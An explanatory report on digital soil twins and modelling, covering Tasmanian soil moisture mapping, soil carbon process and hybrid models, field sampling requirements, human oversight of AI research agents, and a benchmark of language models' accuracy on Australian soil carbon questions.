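Minasny's group had already built something close to a digital soil twin. *Mapping near-real-time soil moisture dynamics over Tasmania with transfer learning* (Widyastuti, Padarian and colleagues, 2025) presents a daily soil moisture map of the island, with cells 80 metres across and two depth layers, 0–30 and 30–60 centimetres. The map combines NASA's satellite-based moisture estimates, rainfall and temperature, and maps of elevation, land cover and soil properties.

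The team had little local data, with 9,825 observations from 39 Tasmanian probes, only six of which had run for more than a year. So they trained a neural network on 51,411 observations from elsewhere in Australia, kept some of its layers fixed and retrained the rest on the Tasmanian data. They tested this method by repeatedly leaving out one probe, training without it and predicting its readings. The average error was 0.07 in both soil layers, compared with 0.12 for the same type of network trained only on the wider Australian data and 0.13 for one trained only on Tasmanian data. The average correlation between predictions and probe readings was 0.77 in the upper soil layer and 0.69 in the lower.

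NASA's estimates were already off by only 0.08 to 0.09, and at a typical station they tracked changes in moisture about as well as the new map did. The network mainly added finer detail and a better estimate of how wet each place is. An error of 0.07 in the top 300 millimetres amounts to 21 millimetres of water, perhaps half of what a loam can hold there for plants. That is accurate enough to show that a district is drying out, but not for a farmer to decide whether to irrigate today.

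The map's correlation with the probes was only about 0.1 in both layers within spring, compared with around 0.7 in summer. The network also did poorly in the western peatlands, which have more than 20% organic carbon, while no soil in the training data had more than 15%. It predicted that the upper layer there was almost entirely water and the layer below almost dry. The western soils are thin, which may explain some of the dryness, but a model with a proper water budget would at least limit the water to the available pore space.

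State land managers nevertheless use the map to see when districts enter and leave drought, and fire managers are examining whether it can help them plan controlled burns, according to AZoLifeSciences' *How a Graduate Student Delivered a Real-Time Soil Moisture Map*. The article overstates the map's resolution, giving it as 80 square metres when each cell covers 6,400, and it gives the depth as 80 centimetres instead of 60.

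AZoLifeSciences also quotes Widyastuti as saying that the software combines real-time data from the 39 probes with local rainfall. However, the published method uses probe data to train and test the network and does not feed it current readings. If a probe reads 0.30 this morning where the map shows 0.24, the map stays at 0.24. The map does receive some indirect correction, because NASA's estimates come from a loop of the kind described above, but those estimates arrive about three days late.

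Turning the map into a twin would require a step that corrects it with probe readings, and a forecast. With a typical map error of 0.08 and a sensor error of 0.02, the correction would give a probe reading a weight of 0.94, greatly improving the estimate at the probe. Estimates for most of Tasmania would improve little, because there is only about one probe per 1,750 square kilometres. For the forecast, Widyastuti and colleagues suggest adding process models. *From Traditional Machine Learning to Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, a review of moisture forecasting, finds that most twins in the field monitor or classify moisture but don't fully forecast it.

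### Why a whole soil is harder than its water

Moisture suits a digital twin because it changes within days and a probe can track it, whereas carbon changes too slowly. In the field described at the start of this report, the average of ten cores had a standard error of about 1.3 grams of carbon per kilogram. If a model's forecast had a standard deviation of 0.5 grams per kilogram, a new ten-core survey would get a weight of 0.13, moving the forecast about an eighth of the way toward the measured value.

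Van der Meij and Finke, who build soil models, make the most detailed case against a twin of a whole soil in *Modelling long-term soil organic carbon sequestration under varying environmental drivers* (2026). They used SoilGen, a process model that calculates 109 properties for each layer of soil in each year. Their simulated soil began as uniform loess, a wind-blown silt, and developed for 8,000 years under forest or steppe. In most runs, the soil was then farmed for 2,000 years, and farming either continued or stopped for the next 2,000. They varied the climate, the erosion rate and four mechanisms that protect carbon from microbes: clay minerals, iron and aluminium, soil crumbs and very small pores.

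In the model, the carbon lost from a pool of size Y in time t is

loss = Y(1 − e^(−abcdRt))

where R is the normal decay rate and a, b and c adjust it for temperature, moisture and crop cover. The factor d stands for protection and runs from 1 (none) down to 0.8.

Soil crumbs at first raised the carbon stock by 20%, but the gain shrank to 8% as water washed out the calcite that helps form them. Clay minerals then gave the carbon the most protection, until farmers spread lime and crumbs again became the main protection. Very slow erosion, at 0.05 millimetres a year, left the soil with more carbon than no erosion did, because it kept calcite-rich material near the surface. Two soils with the same carbon content today could therefore change differently in future because of their histories, and a newly installed sensor can't detect those histories.

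The sizes of these effects depend partly on the researchers' choices. If decay can slow by at most 20%, the final stock can rise by at most 25% (1/0.8), whatever the mechanism. Van der Meij and Finke say they based the range loosely on early findings and gave all four mechanisms the same range to compare sensitivities. The soils were also invented, so the changes over time are predictions for experimenters to check.

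Slow changes in soil carbon are difficult for a digital twin to track. In the simulated recovery after farming, regaining each missing tonne of carbon per hectare took about 8 years in the topsoil and 68 years in the subsoil. At those rates, the topsoil would gain 2.5 tonnes per hectare over 20 years of monitoring and the subsoil 0.3 tonnes, and no ordinary survey would detect the subsoil gain. The researchers warn that real rates may differ.

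Van der Meij and Finke conclude that a true twin of a soil is "out of reach". Soil processes take anything from seconds to millennia, so field monitoring cannot cover them all, and no complete model exists. SoilGen, one of the most extensive models, represents only an estimated 65% of the processes that formed the world's soils. Van der Meij and Finke accept that an incomplete model can be useful for a single purpose, and they propose "topical" twins, each limited to a process or property such as the water cycle or plant growth. Their argument counts against a twin meant to answer any question about a soil, and the Sydney abstract doesn't specify which questions its twins would answer.

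For slow processes such as carbon storage, the proposal recommends starting with a complex model. Researchers would reconstruct the soil's history, calibrate the model and remove the parts that hardly affect the result. They would then test it against monitoring data, using criteria set beforehand, and connect it to live measurements only if it passed. Agents might be most useful at the beginning, since reconstructing a field's history means searching old surveys, weather records and farm accounts.

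A German project is roughly midway along this path. In *Towards a farm-scale digital twin for carbon farming*, Brogi, Bauer and colleagues (2026) modelled water, crops and carbon in 14 fields on one farm over periods of 5 to 16 years. They took 164 soil samples at 56 places and report that the simulations matched the measurements well. In the model, leaving crop residues on the field did more for carbon than the farmer's other measures. The team used the samples to check the model but did not correct it as it ran, so their "twin" is closer to a carefully checked simulation.

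### The soil microbiome as a hard case

International Environmental Technology lists monitoring the soil microbiome, the community of microbes in soil, among the uses the Sydney researchers have in mind. A digital twin of the microbiome would need measurements that a model can use. *Artificial intelligence in soil microbiome-driven agriculture* (Balkrishna, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main methods for studying the microbiome, which measure different aspects of it.

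| Method | What it measures | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Amplicon sequencing | One marker gene, which shows which groups of microbes are present and in what proportions | How many there are and what they are doing |
| Metagenomics | All the DNA in the sample, and so the genes the community has | Whether the microbes are using those genes |
| Metatranscriptomics | RNA, which shows which genes are active | Whether the activity leads to working proteins |
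| Metaproteomics | Proteins, including the enzymes that break down organic matter | Much of the protein, which is hard to extract from soil |

Proportions can mislead because a microbe's share can rise without its numbers changing. If a gram of soil holds 100 million cells each of two bacteria and a drought kills half of the second kind, the first kind's share rises from 50% to 67%. A process model usually tracks microbes as grams of carbon, so a twin would also need a measurement of the total amount of microbes to compare its forecast with the reading.

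Timing is another problem. When rain wets a dry soil, microbial activity can surge within hours, while collecting, sequencing and analysing a sample usually takes days or weeks. RNA reflects activity at the moment of sampling, so the result is out of date by the time it reaches the model. DNA, by contrast, can remain in the soil after the cells die, and this relic DNA may inflate estimates of diversity. Balkrishna and colleagues add that a single sampling gives a distorted picture because microbial communities vary with season and location.

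The review also gives reasons for caution about prediction. Many studies test their models only on parts of the same dataset, and microbial signals transfer poorly between farming regions. Few studies compare a model that includes microbes with one that uses only soil chemistry and climate. Acidity and moisture strongly affect which microbes live in a soil, so sequencing may add little to what a cheap acidity test and a moisture probe already show. Anyone proposing a microbiome twin should first compare models with and without microbial data.

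A twin of decomposition would be easier to build, because many different microbes can break down organic matter and the twin may not need to identify which ones are present. It could forecast the carbon dioxide leaving the soil and correct itself every hour using a gas sensor. It would not forecast a particular disease or nitrogen-fixing bacterium, for which the species matters.

### What early warning would require

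科学网 mentioned early warnings for land managers about water stress, nutrient loss, compaction and erosion. Each warning needs a measurement and a threshold at which that measurement indicates a problem. Thresholds are often missing because the links between indicators of soil health and how soils function are not yet fully established, according to Zeng, Verhoef and colleagues (2025) in *Monitoring and modeling the soil-plant system toward understanding soil health*.

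Water stress is the most promising. Moisture content alone isn't enough, because at 0.20 plants may wilt in a clay but have water to spare in a sand. Water tension sensors measure how tightly the soil holds its water, which is closer to what roots experience. *Multi-Channel Soil Moisture Measurement* installed both kinds of sensor at three depths beside five street trees in Hanover. A farm would likewise need sensors throughout the root zone, along with a weather forecast. *Rhizosphere Microbiome Engineering for Climate-Smart Agriculture* lists canopy temperature among the key variables for field sensors. Canopy temperature rises when plants run short of water, so measuring it detects stress that has already begun.

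To estimate nutrient loss, the twin needs a nitrate sensor below most of the roots and the amount of water draining past it. If 50 millimetres of water containing 20 milligrams of nitrogen per litre drains away, a hectare loses 10 kilograms of nitrogen. Drainage is hard to measure directly, so the twin's water model would estimate it. Electrical conductivity is cheaper to measure than nitrate but responds to all dissolved salts. The farmer needs the warning before heavy rain, while there is still time to delay the fertiliser.

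A heavy machine can compact wet soil in one pass, and a sensor that detects the damage afterwards cannot prevent it. The useful measurements are the moisture at the depth the load will reach, the weight on each wheel and the tyre pressure. Researchers can check for compaction by pushing a rod into the ground and recording the resistance, but they must also measure moisture, because dry soil resists more than wet soil even without compaction.

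To forecast erosion, the twin would need rain gauges that record intensity from minute to minute, recent images of bare ground, and a detailed terrain model. To correct the forecast, it would also need a way to measure soil loss, such as a sensor for sediment in the water leaving the field. Measuring the height of the ground wouldn't work, because losing about 6 tonnes of soil per hectare in a year lowers the surface by only half a millimetre, and a single pass of the plough changes its height by far more.

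## Trying out climate adaptation in models

Climate adaptation means changing how people manage land so that a changing climate does less harm. It takes longer than responding to an early warning, which helps a farmer through a bad week or season. In the abstract on the Lifeboat Foundation site, Minasny, McBratney and colleagues list "simulating climate-driven changes in soil function" among the jobs for agents. With these simulations, land managers could compare strategies before committing a field to one for twenty years.

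### Adaptation and carbon storage

Adaptation reduces the harm from warming, while mitigation slows the warming itself. A farmer who sows wheat two weeks earlier so that it ripens before the worst heat is adapting, though this hardly changes the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Turning a distant corner of her farm into forest would be mitigation because it stores carbon, but it would do little to protect the wheat.

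Some measures both store carbon and help farms adapt to climate change. A cover crop, which grows between one cash crop and the next, adds roots and leaves to the soil and shields the surface from heavy rain. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Advancing Soil Organic Carbon Prediction* that building up soil carbon keeps farmland productive as well as removing carbon dioxide from the air. Brogi and colleagues think their model of a German farm could help farmers adapt to climate change as well as manage carbon. But the two aims can conflict. In a dry region, a cover crop uses water that the next crop will need, so it may store carbon but make a drought worse.

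Extra soil carbon protects crops from drought less than people often assume. Minasny and McBratney combined published measurements in 2018 and found that 10 more grams of organic carbon per kilogram let a soil hold only about 1.2 millimetres more plant-available water per 100 millimetres of depth. Adding 10 tonnes of carbon per hectare to the top 30 centimetres raises the concentration by about 2.6 grams per kilogram, which adds less than a millimetre of available water. A crop can use that up in a few hours on a hot day. A cover crop probably helps more by keeping the surface open, so that rain soaks in instead of running off. A model for adaptation therefore has to forecast infiltration as well as carbon.

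Researchers already test farm management practices in models without AI agents. *New study demonstrates high potential for multi-model assessment of regenerative farm practices* (Kozlowski, 2025) describes how a team led by Bruno Basso of Michigan State University ran eight cropping models under eight management scenarios across about 46 million hectares of the US Midwest. AlphaGalileo's *Suite of Models Shows Some Positive Effects of Climate-Smart Ag Practices* covers a smaller study, in which Ellen Maas and Debjani Sihi used three models at two long-term research sites. Both studies focused on soil carbon and greenhouse gases, so they were mainly about mitigation.

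In *Soil health forecasting*, Rasche, Mkuhlani and Vanlauwe (2026) come closer to the Sydney idea. They want to estimate how soil functions would develop under alternative management, because current monitoring gives farmers little guidance about the future. They say this approach may have potential.

### A soil that warms by 2°C

The simple model from the discussion of carbon saturation is enough to show how such a trial works:

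dC/dt = I − kC

This time, I is all the plant carbon that enters the soil each year, and k is the fraction of the whole stock that decays each year. With the illustrative values I = 1.5 and k = 0.03, the stock settles at I/k, or 50 tonnes per hectare.

Warming speeds up decay. If the decay rate doubles for every 10°C, 2°C of warming multiplies k by 2^(2/10), or about 1.15, and the stock settles near 43.5 tonnes. To hold it at 50, the farmer needs inputs of about 1.72 tonnes a year. That would preserve the soil and keep 6.5 tonnes of carbon, equal to about 24 tonnes of carbon dioxide, out of the air. A carbon scheme that paid only for increases above today's stock would not pay her for this.

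Nobody knows exactly how strongly decay in a given field responds to warming, so the table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger response. The last column shows the results if the farmer plants a cover crop that adds 0.25 tonnes of carbon a year.

| Rise in decay per 10°C | Final stock (t C per hectare) | Yearly input that holds 50 t | Final stock with cover crop |
|---|---|---|---|
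| 1.5-fold | 46.1 | 1.63 | 53.8 |
| 2-fold | 43.5 | 1.72 | 50.8 |
| 3-fold | 40.1 | 1.87 | 46.8 |

In the first two cases, the cover crop is enough to hold the stock at 50 tonnes. In the third, the farmer needs something more, such as compost, so the advice depends on one uncertain parameter. Compost made from another farm's straw would help her field, but it mostly moves carbon from one place to another.

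It has much less effect on the benefit of the cover crop. In all three cases, the soil ends up with about 7 or 8 tonnes more carbon than it would without the crop. In this example, at least, the model is better at comparing strategies than at predicting the farmer's final carbon stock.

The warming may also change plant growth. If drought cut inputs by 10% and decay doubled per 10°C, the stock would settle at about 39 tonnes, slightly less than if decay tripled per 10°C without drought. In a cold region, a longer growing season could raise inputs enough to cancel the loss. The equation also leaves out any mineral limit on carbon and gives all carbon the same decay rate.

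### Process models and their errors

Working process models contain many such equations, one for each form of carbon at each depth. According to Ding and colleagues, the modeller usually begins with a "spin-up", running the model for hundreds or thousands of simulated years until the carbon stops changing. She then sets the starting stock from measurements, adjusts the parameters until the model matches measured carbon (calibration), and checks it against measurements she has not used (validation). She tries out new management only after these steps.

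The spin-up assumes that the soil was in balance, and Ding and colleagues warn that few soils are. Suppose a field holds 50 tonnes of carbon today but is still losing it because the old pasture was ploughed up. Its inputs are 1.5 tonnes and its true decay rate is 0.0375, so it is heading for 40 tonnes even without warming. A modeller who assumes balance will infer a decay rate of 0.03, and ten years later may attribute losses from ploughing to warming.

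Ding and colleagues report that two people using the same model for the same purpose often calibrate it differently, partly because they choose which parameters to adjust based on the data they have.

The older Century model divides carbon into conceptual pools that no laboratory can separate. Millennial v2, a newer, more detailed process model presented in Abramoff (2022), has pools that correspond to measurable fractions. In an earlier test, *Site-level simulations of measurable soil fractions* (Abramoff, Guenet and colleagues, 2021) found that Millennial v2 generally predicted soil carbon better than Century did, though the gain was modest. Typical errors ranged from 1.98 to 4.76 kilograms for Millennial v2, compared with 2.23 to 4.8 for Century.

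Mingxi Zhang and Raphael Viscarra Rossel applied Millennial v2 to the Australian rangelands. Site-specific data, better estimates of how much carbon the minerals can hold, and parameters that vary from place to place all improved the model. But according to *Soil carbon models, process realism, and AI*, its predictions remained uncertain and depended strongly on how the researchers had constrained it. The commentary points out that a detailed model exposes uncertainty that was hidden in older models, and that reducing it takes far more measurements.

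Another response is to run several models and average them. *Ensemble agroecosystem modeling enhances predictions of crop yields and soil carbon* (Gautam, Jung and colleagues, 2026) did this for US cropland with DAYCENT, DNDC and ECOSYS. Rattan Lal, a co-author, was one of the outside scientists invited to the seminar on the Sydney paper. The average predicted crop yields more accurately than any single model. The observed median corn yield was 8.5 tonnes per hectare. The ensemble gave 7.7, while ECOSYS gave 4.4 even though it represents plants and microbes in the most detail.

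For soil carbon, the ensemble gave 55 tonnes per hectare in the top 30 centimetres, compared with 48 measured. The typical error at a site was much larger than that difference. The abstract gives it as 25 tonnes, but in a test that calibrated the models on half the data and checked them on the other half, it was 47 tonnes for the first half and 46 for the second. Gautam and colleagues rightly take the similarity of these two errors as a sign that the models were not overfitted, but both errors are nearly as large as the typical stock.

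In the public review of the paper, a referee asked Gautam how meaningful the simulated yearly changes were, given the ensemble's accuracy. Most of the changes on the draft map were within 2 tonnes per hectare, up or down. Researchers can partly defend such estimates because a consistent error cancels out. If a model puts a field's carbon 20 tonnes too high in both 2014 and 2023, that error doesn't affect the difference between the two years. But confirming this requires repeated measurements of the same soils, and the survey data used in this test record stocks, not changes.

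The referee also doubted that a 4-kilometre grid was fine enough for carbon credits, and noted that the simulations, which covered conventional corn and soybean from 2014 to 2023, did not include regenerative practices. The ensemble therefore provides a baseline for adaptation research, but it has not yet been used to compare adaptation strategies.

### Whether machine learning makes a fair rival

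A machine-learning model can predict carbon directly from climate, plants and soil properties, without process equations. *Towards resolving poor performance of mechanistic soil organic carbon models* (Wang et al., 2025) compared a random forest with two process models, MIMICS and the more complex MES-C, using soil profiles from around the world. The random forest predicted carbon more accurately.

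Wang's team then found that the main variable missing from the process models was cation exchange capacity, a measure of how many positively charged nutrients a soil can hold. The models also gave soil texture too much weight. In them, carbon rose steadily with plant growth, but the observations showed a more complicated pattern.

Philippe Baveye, who had argued that soil science needs theory before more data, asked in a public comment whether such comparisons are meaningful. He pointed out that MIMICS uses only four variables, and was perplexed that it performed about as well as MES-C. Lingfei Wang conceded that a random forest with more variables may naturally do better, but replied that her team was using it to find faults in the process models, not to see which model did best. She also agreed to stop calling the process models "mechanistic", since they leave out many processes.

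Two anonymous referees also raised problems with the diagnosis. One objected that the team blamed the structure of the process models for errors that the inputs could have caused. For example, satellite estimates of plant growth overstate the carbon reaching the soil, because part of the litter decays before it gets there. The team had also adjusted six parameters to match what seemed to be a single output, total carbon, and many combinations of six values can produce the same total. Organic matter also provides much of a soil's cation exchange capacity, so using this measure to predict carbon is partly circular.

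The other referee noted that plant growth ranked below climate as a predictor. A process model still needs to include plant growth, because it supplies the carbon. A variable's rank in a random forest measures how much it helps the prediction once the other variables are known, not what it does in the soil.

So Baveye's objection is sound if the comparison is meant to show which approach better represents soil processes. The comparison is still useful for mapping today's carbon, since the random forest makes the better map. But adaptation requires forecasts of change, which Wang's comparison did not test. A random forest can learn that soils in warmer places hold less carbon, but those soils have had thousands of years to adjust, so it cannot predict how far a farmer's soil will have changed by 2046. *Soil carbon models, process realism, and AI* includes a warning from the modeller Georgii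 Alexandrov that a neural network can fit closely within its training range and fail badly outside it. Global warming will take some soils outside that range.

A fairer comparison would use long-running field experiments. Researchers would give both kinds of model the same inputs and the first few decades of measurements, then score their forecasts of the later decades.

### Hybrid models

Hybrid models try to combine the strengths of process models and neural networks. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)* that process models contain many unknown parameters and often fit observations poorly, while neural networks learn from data without the constraints of known science. In July 2026, the same group at Cornell University published a larger hybrid in *Biogeochemistry-Informed Neural Network (BINN v1.0) for improving accuracy of model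 prediction* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026). It places a neural network in front of an established process model, the soil carbon part of the Community Land Model.

For each site, the neural network receives the location and 60 facts about the climate, plants and soil. It produces 21 parameters for the process model, such as how fast the most stable carbon decays, and a formula keeps each within a plausible range based on earlier research. The process model then calculates the carbon in seven pools in each of 20 layers, down to 8 metres. A program compares the result with the measured carbon and works backwards through all the equations to find how each weight in the neural network should change. After many rounds, the network has learned how the parameters vary across the country, although nobody has measured them directly.

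Xu and colleagues trained and tested BINN on 25,925 soil profiles from the United States. BINN scored 0.61 on profiles it had not seen, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average everywhere. An earlier hybrid called PRODA, which calibrates the process model separately at every site, was about as accurate. But PRODA would take an estimated 578 hours to process 2,000 profiles on one computer, while BINN took 10.5.

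These scores probably overstate somewhat how well both models perform. Xu and colleagues chose the test profiles at random, which is an easier test than the held-out clusters that Cheng and colleagues used in Australia. BINN and PRODA broadly agree on how the processes vary across the country, which is good evidence that the faster method works. But both contain the same process model, so a mistake in its equations would affect both.

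BINN's main limitation for adaptation is that it calculates the stock at which a soil would settle. Its central formula is the I/k of the simple example, written for 140 pools, and some of its inputs come from a simulation of the preindustrial climate. Xu and colleagues justify this by pointing out that recent disturbances are small compared with a stock that built up over thousands of years. This is reasonable for explaining the stock, but an adaptation model has to forecast exactly those small changes. Researchers could put BINN's parameters into the full process model, run it forward under a warmer climate, and then check the result against repeated measurements of the same soils.

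They would also need to examine the parameters first, because today's stock alone does not determine them. A stock of 50 tonnes could come from inputs of 1.5 and a decay rate of 0.03, or from inputs of 3 and a decay rate of 0.06. After the same warming, both soils would settle at 43.5 tonnes, but the second would get there twice as fast.

Xu and colleagues tested for this problem with artificial data whose true parameters they knew. BINN recovered the five most influential parameters well, with an average correlation of 0.88. It mostly placed parameters with little influence on the stock near the middle of their permitted range, whatever their true values. Temperature sensitivity is one of the 21 parameters but not one of the top five. A national soil survey may therefore provide relatively little information about temperature sensitivity, the number that changed the advice in the warming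 example.

### Why field tests stay slow

Only measurements in the field can show whether a model's advice was right. To detect a change of d tonnes per hectare between two dates, researchers need about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

samples at each date, where s is the standard deviation among samples. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With a spread of 10 tonnes and a change of 3, they need about 174 independent samples at each date. Halving the change to 1.5 tonnes would raise this to nearly 700.

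The samples must be independent, so 174 cores from one corner of a field would not be enough. Returning to the same spots reduces the number needed, because much of the spread comes from permanent differences between places. If measurements from the two visits correlate at 0.7, about 52 spots are enough. Some of the spread remains because the second core has to come from beside the first hole.

Researchers then have to wait, because in the warming example the soil takes about 18 years to lose 3 tonnes if decay doubles with each 10°C of warming. After 20 years, it has lost 1.9 tonnes if decay rises 1.5-fold per 10°C, 3.2 tonnes if it doubles and 5.2 tonnes if it triples. Researchers would need about 140 samples at each date to distinguish a 1.5-fold rise from a tripling, and about 850 to distinguish it from a doubling.

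The changes forecast for real soils are similar in size. *A warming climate will make Australian soil a net emitter* predicts that Australian soils will lose an average of 0.014 to 0.077 tonnes of carbon per hectare a year between 2020 and 2045. Croplands could gain as much as 0.19 tonnes a year through better management, although the gain shrinks later in the century as the climate warms. Even at that rate, a 3-tonne gain would take 16 years. If the spread were again 10 tonnes, researchers would need about 70 samples at each date to detect the cropland gain after 25 years, and more than 400 to detect the largest average loss. The spread would be much wider across a whole continent.

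Measuring soil carbon can take a lot of labour. In one recent project, more than 50 people worked over three years on a survey that took 2,257 cores from 908 sites on cattle properties in northern Australia, according to Food Agility's *Three-year research initiative transforms carbon estimation in Australian rangelands*. *Developing a tool to assess soil carbon sequestration potential* (Guerschman, Crossley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team used spectroscopy to estimate carbon every 5 centimetres down to 120 centimetres, which could be as many as 54,000 estimates. Someone will have to return and take new cores to measure how the carbon has changed.

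### Which steps agents could shorten

Most of the time savings would come before the fieldwork. Agents could collect weather records and soil surveys, convert them into the format a model requires, write and repair code, and record every choice. They could also calibrate a model in twenty defensible ways and report how much the forecasts differ. This would address the problem Ding and colleagues describe, that two modellers get different answers, provided the agents don't all make the same choices because they run on the same language model.

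A first version of BINN took 52.5 hours to process the 2,000 profiles. Replacing its loops with calculations on whole arrays cut that to 10.5 hours. Coding agents can now do much of this kind of programming.

*Soil carbon models, process realism, and AI* also describes agents as assistants that assemble data, calibrate models, compare scenarios and record where everything came from. It expects other kinds of AI to do much of the scientific work inside the models. For example, researchers can train a neural network to imitate a slow process model, then use it to run thousands of scenarios quickly. An agent would choose which scenarios to run and would collect the results. The commentary cautions that better coordination cannot make up for weak science.

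Faster modelling would barely shorten the process. If the modelling takes a year and the field trial takes 18, cutting the modelling to a month reduces the total from 19 years to about 18. The larger benefit would come from choosing better trials. A research station with land for three long experiments might have thirty combinations of crops, tillage and compost to choose from. Agents could run all thirty in several models, assuming both weak and strong responses to warming, and pick the ones that do well in nearly every run.

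Some adaptation strategies can be tested without an 18-year trial. Researchers can measure within a season or two whether a cover crop helps rain soak in or leaves the next crop short of water, and a model that gets this wrong should be corrected before anybody relies on its carbon forecast for 2046. A farmer choosing a strategy also has to consider costs and labour. *Earth Science Foundation Models* describes "AI Earth Scientists" that would combine environmental and socioeconomic data and propose solutions, which is roughly what that farmer would need.

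No published study appears to have used agents to run a soil carbon model and compare adaptation strategies. Simulations don't appear in the public accounts of the Sydney trial either. Among the systems described earlier, AgriWorld comes closest, because its agent ran crop simulations to answer "what if" questions. A soil version could start with a task that is easier to check, such as calibrating an established model on the early records of a long field experiment and predicting the later ones. The measurements already exist, so researchers could score the agents within weeks.

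## Human oversight and the limits of the tools

Researchers who score agents on old field records still have to choose the records, set the pass mark and decide what a successful agent may do next. Minasny, McBratney and colleagues call human oversight "non-negotiable" and see AI as a tool that augments scientists. According to 科学网, the obstacles to widespread use include data quality, transparency, bias, computing cost and ethical governance.

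### Directing the work and checking it

A person directs the agents by deciding what they investigate, which material they use and when they stop, and checks the finished output by comparing it with evidence. Good checking can't make up for poor direction. Suppose a farmer in a dry district wants her crops to survive droughts, and a scientist asks the agents how to raise the carbon content of her soil. Their answer could be right in every detail and still hardly help her, because extra carbon adds very little to the water that plants can use.

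The table gives examples of both jobs at each stage of a project.

| Stage | Directing | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Decide whether the project is about carbon, drought or yield | Ask the people who need the answer whether it would change what they do |
| Sources | Choose the databases, languages and dates to search, and the claims to distrust | Open a random sample of the papers and compare them with the agents' summary |
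| Hypothesis | Choose the idea that deserves years of fieldwork | Confirm that a rival explanation predicts a different result |
| Experiment | Set the budget, the sites and the result that would count as failure | Recalculate the number of samples, and walk over the sites before anyone digs |
| Advice to land managers | Decide how much risk the advice may ask a farmer to take | Compare the advice with local trials and with what the farmer knows about the field |

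In the Sydney trial, the researchers chose the question and supplied the papers, and experts assessed the hypotheses at the end. The public accounts don't mention anyone intervening while the agents worked, when a scientist could have told them to drop a familiar idea and pursue a less familiar one.

People can also oversee a system in name only. In *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, Hosseini, Murad and Resnik compare researchers who rely too much on agents with drivers who crash while using driving assistance. A machine can't be held responsible for an error, and a person who lacked the training to spot it or could not have understood the result isn't fully responsible either. Nobody is then accountable for the error, even if a government has based its farm policy on it.

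The University of Sydney proposal suggests that a research team might appoint an "AI guarantor", who takes responsibility for whatever the agents contributed. The guarantor would need enough time to check that work. If agents produce in an hour what takes a week to check, the guarantor must either delay the project or approve work without reading it. A team could avoid this by limiting the agents' output to what the guarantor can check.

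### How accurate language models are on soil carbon

How much checking the agents need depends on how often they are wrong. The most direct evidence of error rates on soil carbon questions comes from the Australian benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, who tested seven language models between 29 September and 5 October 2026. The models had no search, calculator or other tools, and their reasoning was off or at its lowest setting. Each model answered every question 20 times, for a planned total of 145,040 answers.

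In the first of three tasks, the models estimated the carbon concentration in the top 10 centimetres of the 308 paddocks, once from little more than the location and once with other soil measurements and past land use added. In the second, they calculated carbon stocks for 120 invented cases, using the stock equation from the start of this account, which the researchers supplied. In the third, they had to pick the paddock with more carbon in each of 300 pairs.

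| Model | Average error, location only (g C per kg) | Average error, with soil data (g C per kg) | Stocks within 2% of the right answer | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.78 | 3.62 | 89.0% | 94.6% |
| Grok 4.6 | 10.02 | 3.82 | 83.2% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.11 | 4.24 | 84.0% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.97 | 5.11 | 78.2% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.87 | 6.34 | 76.1% | 93.5% |
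| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.87 | 6.65 | 76.7% | 94.3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 11.51 | 10.00 | 38.9% | 90.5% |

Given only the location, all seven models did better than a random forest (14.3) and better than always guessing the median of the training paddocks (13.5). This is less impressive than it sounds, because the forest had to predict regions where it had no measurements, while the language models may have been trained on published Australian soil data.

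Adding the soil measurements cut the language models' errors by 13% to 62% and the random forest's error to 3.1. But the measurements included total nitrogen, and organic matter in farm soils usually contains about 10 to 12 times as much carbon as nitrogen. A soil with 2 grams of nitrogen per kilogram therefore probably has 20 to 24 grams of carbon. Cheng and colleagues think nitrogen may explain part of the improvement, but they added all the measurements at once and can't separate the effects. Many laboratories measure carbon and nitrogen in the same machine, so someone who has the nitrogen figure often doesn't need a carbon estimate.

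Even the lowest average error, 3.6 grams, is three times the rise that five years of better management produced in the earlier monitoring example. The models also tended to underestimate the soils richest in carbon, so a land manager who used the estimates to decide which soils to protect could overlook those with the most carbon to lose.

In the stock calculations, six of the seven models were right at least 93% of the time when the numbers came in the equation's own units and the soil had no stones. When the researchers expressed one quantity in a different unit, without changing the amount of carbon, the accuracy of those six fell by 22 to 45 percentage points. For example, if the thickness of a 10-centimetre layer is given as 100 millimetres, a model that puts 100 into the equation instead of 10 will turn a stock of 23.4 tonnes per hectare into 234.

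An agent that can run code, such as AgriWorld's, can use a few lines of software to convert the units and apply the equation correctly every time. But the agent still has to copy the numbers and their units into the program. If it misreads a unit in a paper, the result will be wrong even though the program runs correctly. People should therefore check the units entered into the calculation as well as the result.

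In the pair comparisons, most of the errors came from 52 pairs of paddocks with similar carbon contents. The models got 59% to 71% of these right, compared with 50% for guessing. Mistral Medium 3.5 was about 18 percentage points more likely to be right when the paddock with more carbon came first. A scientist can detect this kind of bias by asking the question again in the opposite order.

Asking the same question again is a much weaker check. Mistral Medium 3.5 often gave almost the same concentration every time, yet it had the largest errors. Claude Sonnet 5 gave widely scattered answers to some of the stock calculations, so repeating those questions would have revealed a problem. Because 99.98% of the answers were in a usable format, software that only checks whether an answer is a number would have missed almost every mistake.

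These settings were for quick answers, and stronger models with reasoning and a calculator would probably do better. Cheng and colleagues offer the scores as a baseline for testing systems with such tools. They recommend different checks for different uses: a rough estimate may be enough to start discussing what to measure, but a carbon contract needs soil measurements and a calculation that an auditor can repeat.

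### Regions with little data

Australia has unusually good soil records, so a model's errors there may be a poor guide to its errors elsewhere. In *What can artificial intelligence do for soil health in agriculture*, Stefan Schweng and colleagues examined the datasets used in AI research on soil health and found too little data from tropical, arid and mild continental climates and from polar tundra.

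An average score can hide poor accuracy in regions with few samples. Suppose 95% of the test samples come from temperate farms, where a model is off by an average of 4 grams of carbon per kilogram, and 5% come from the tropics, where it is off by 15. The overall average error is 4.55, which looks acceptable unless the regions are separated. A tropical farmer who trusts that figure would be relying on predictions with more than three times the error she expects.

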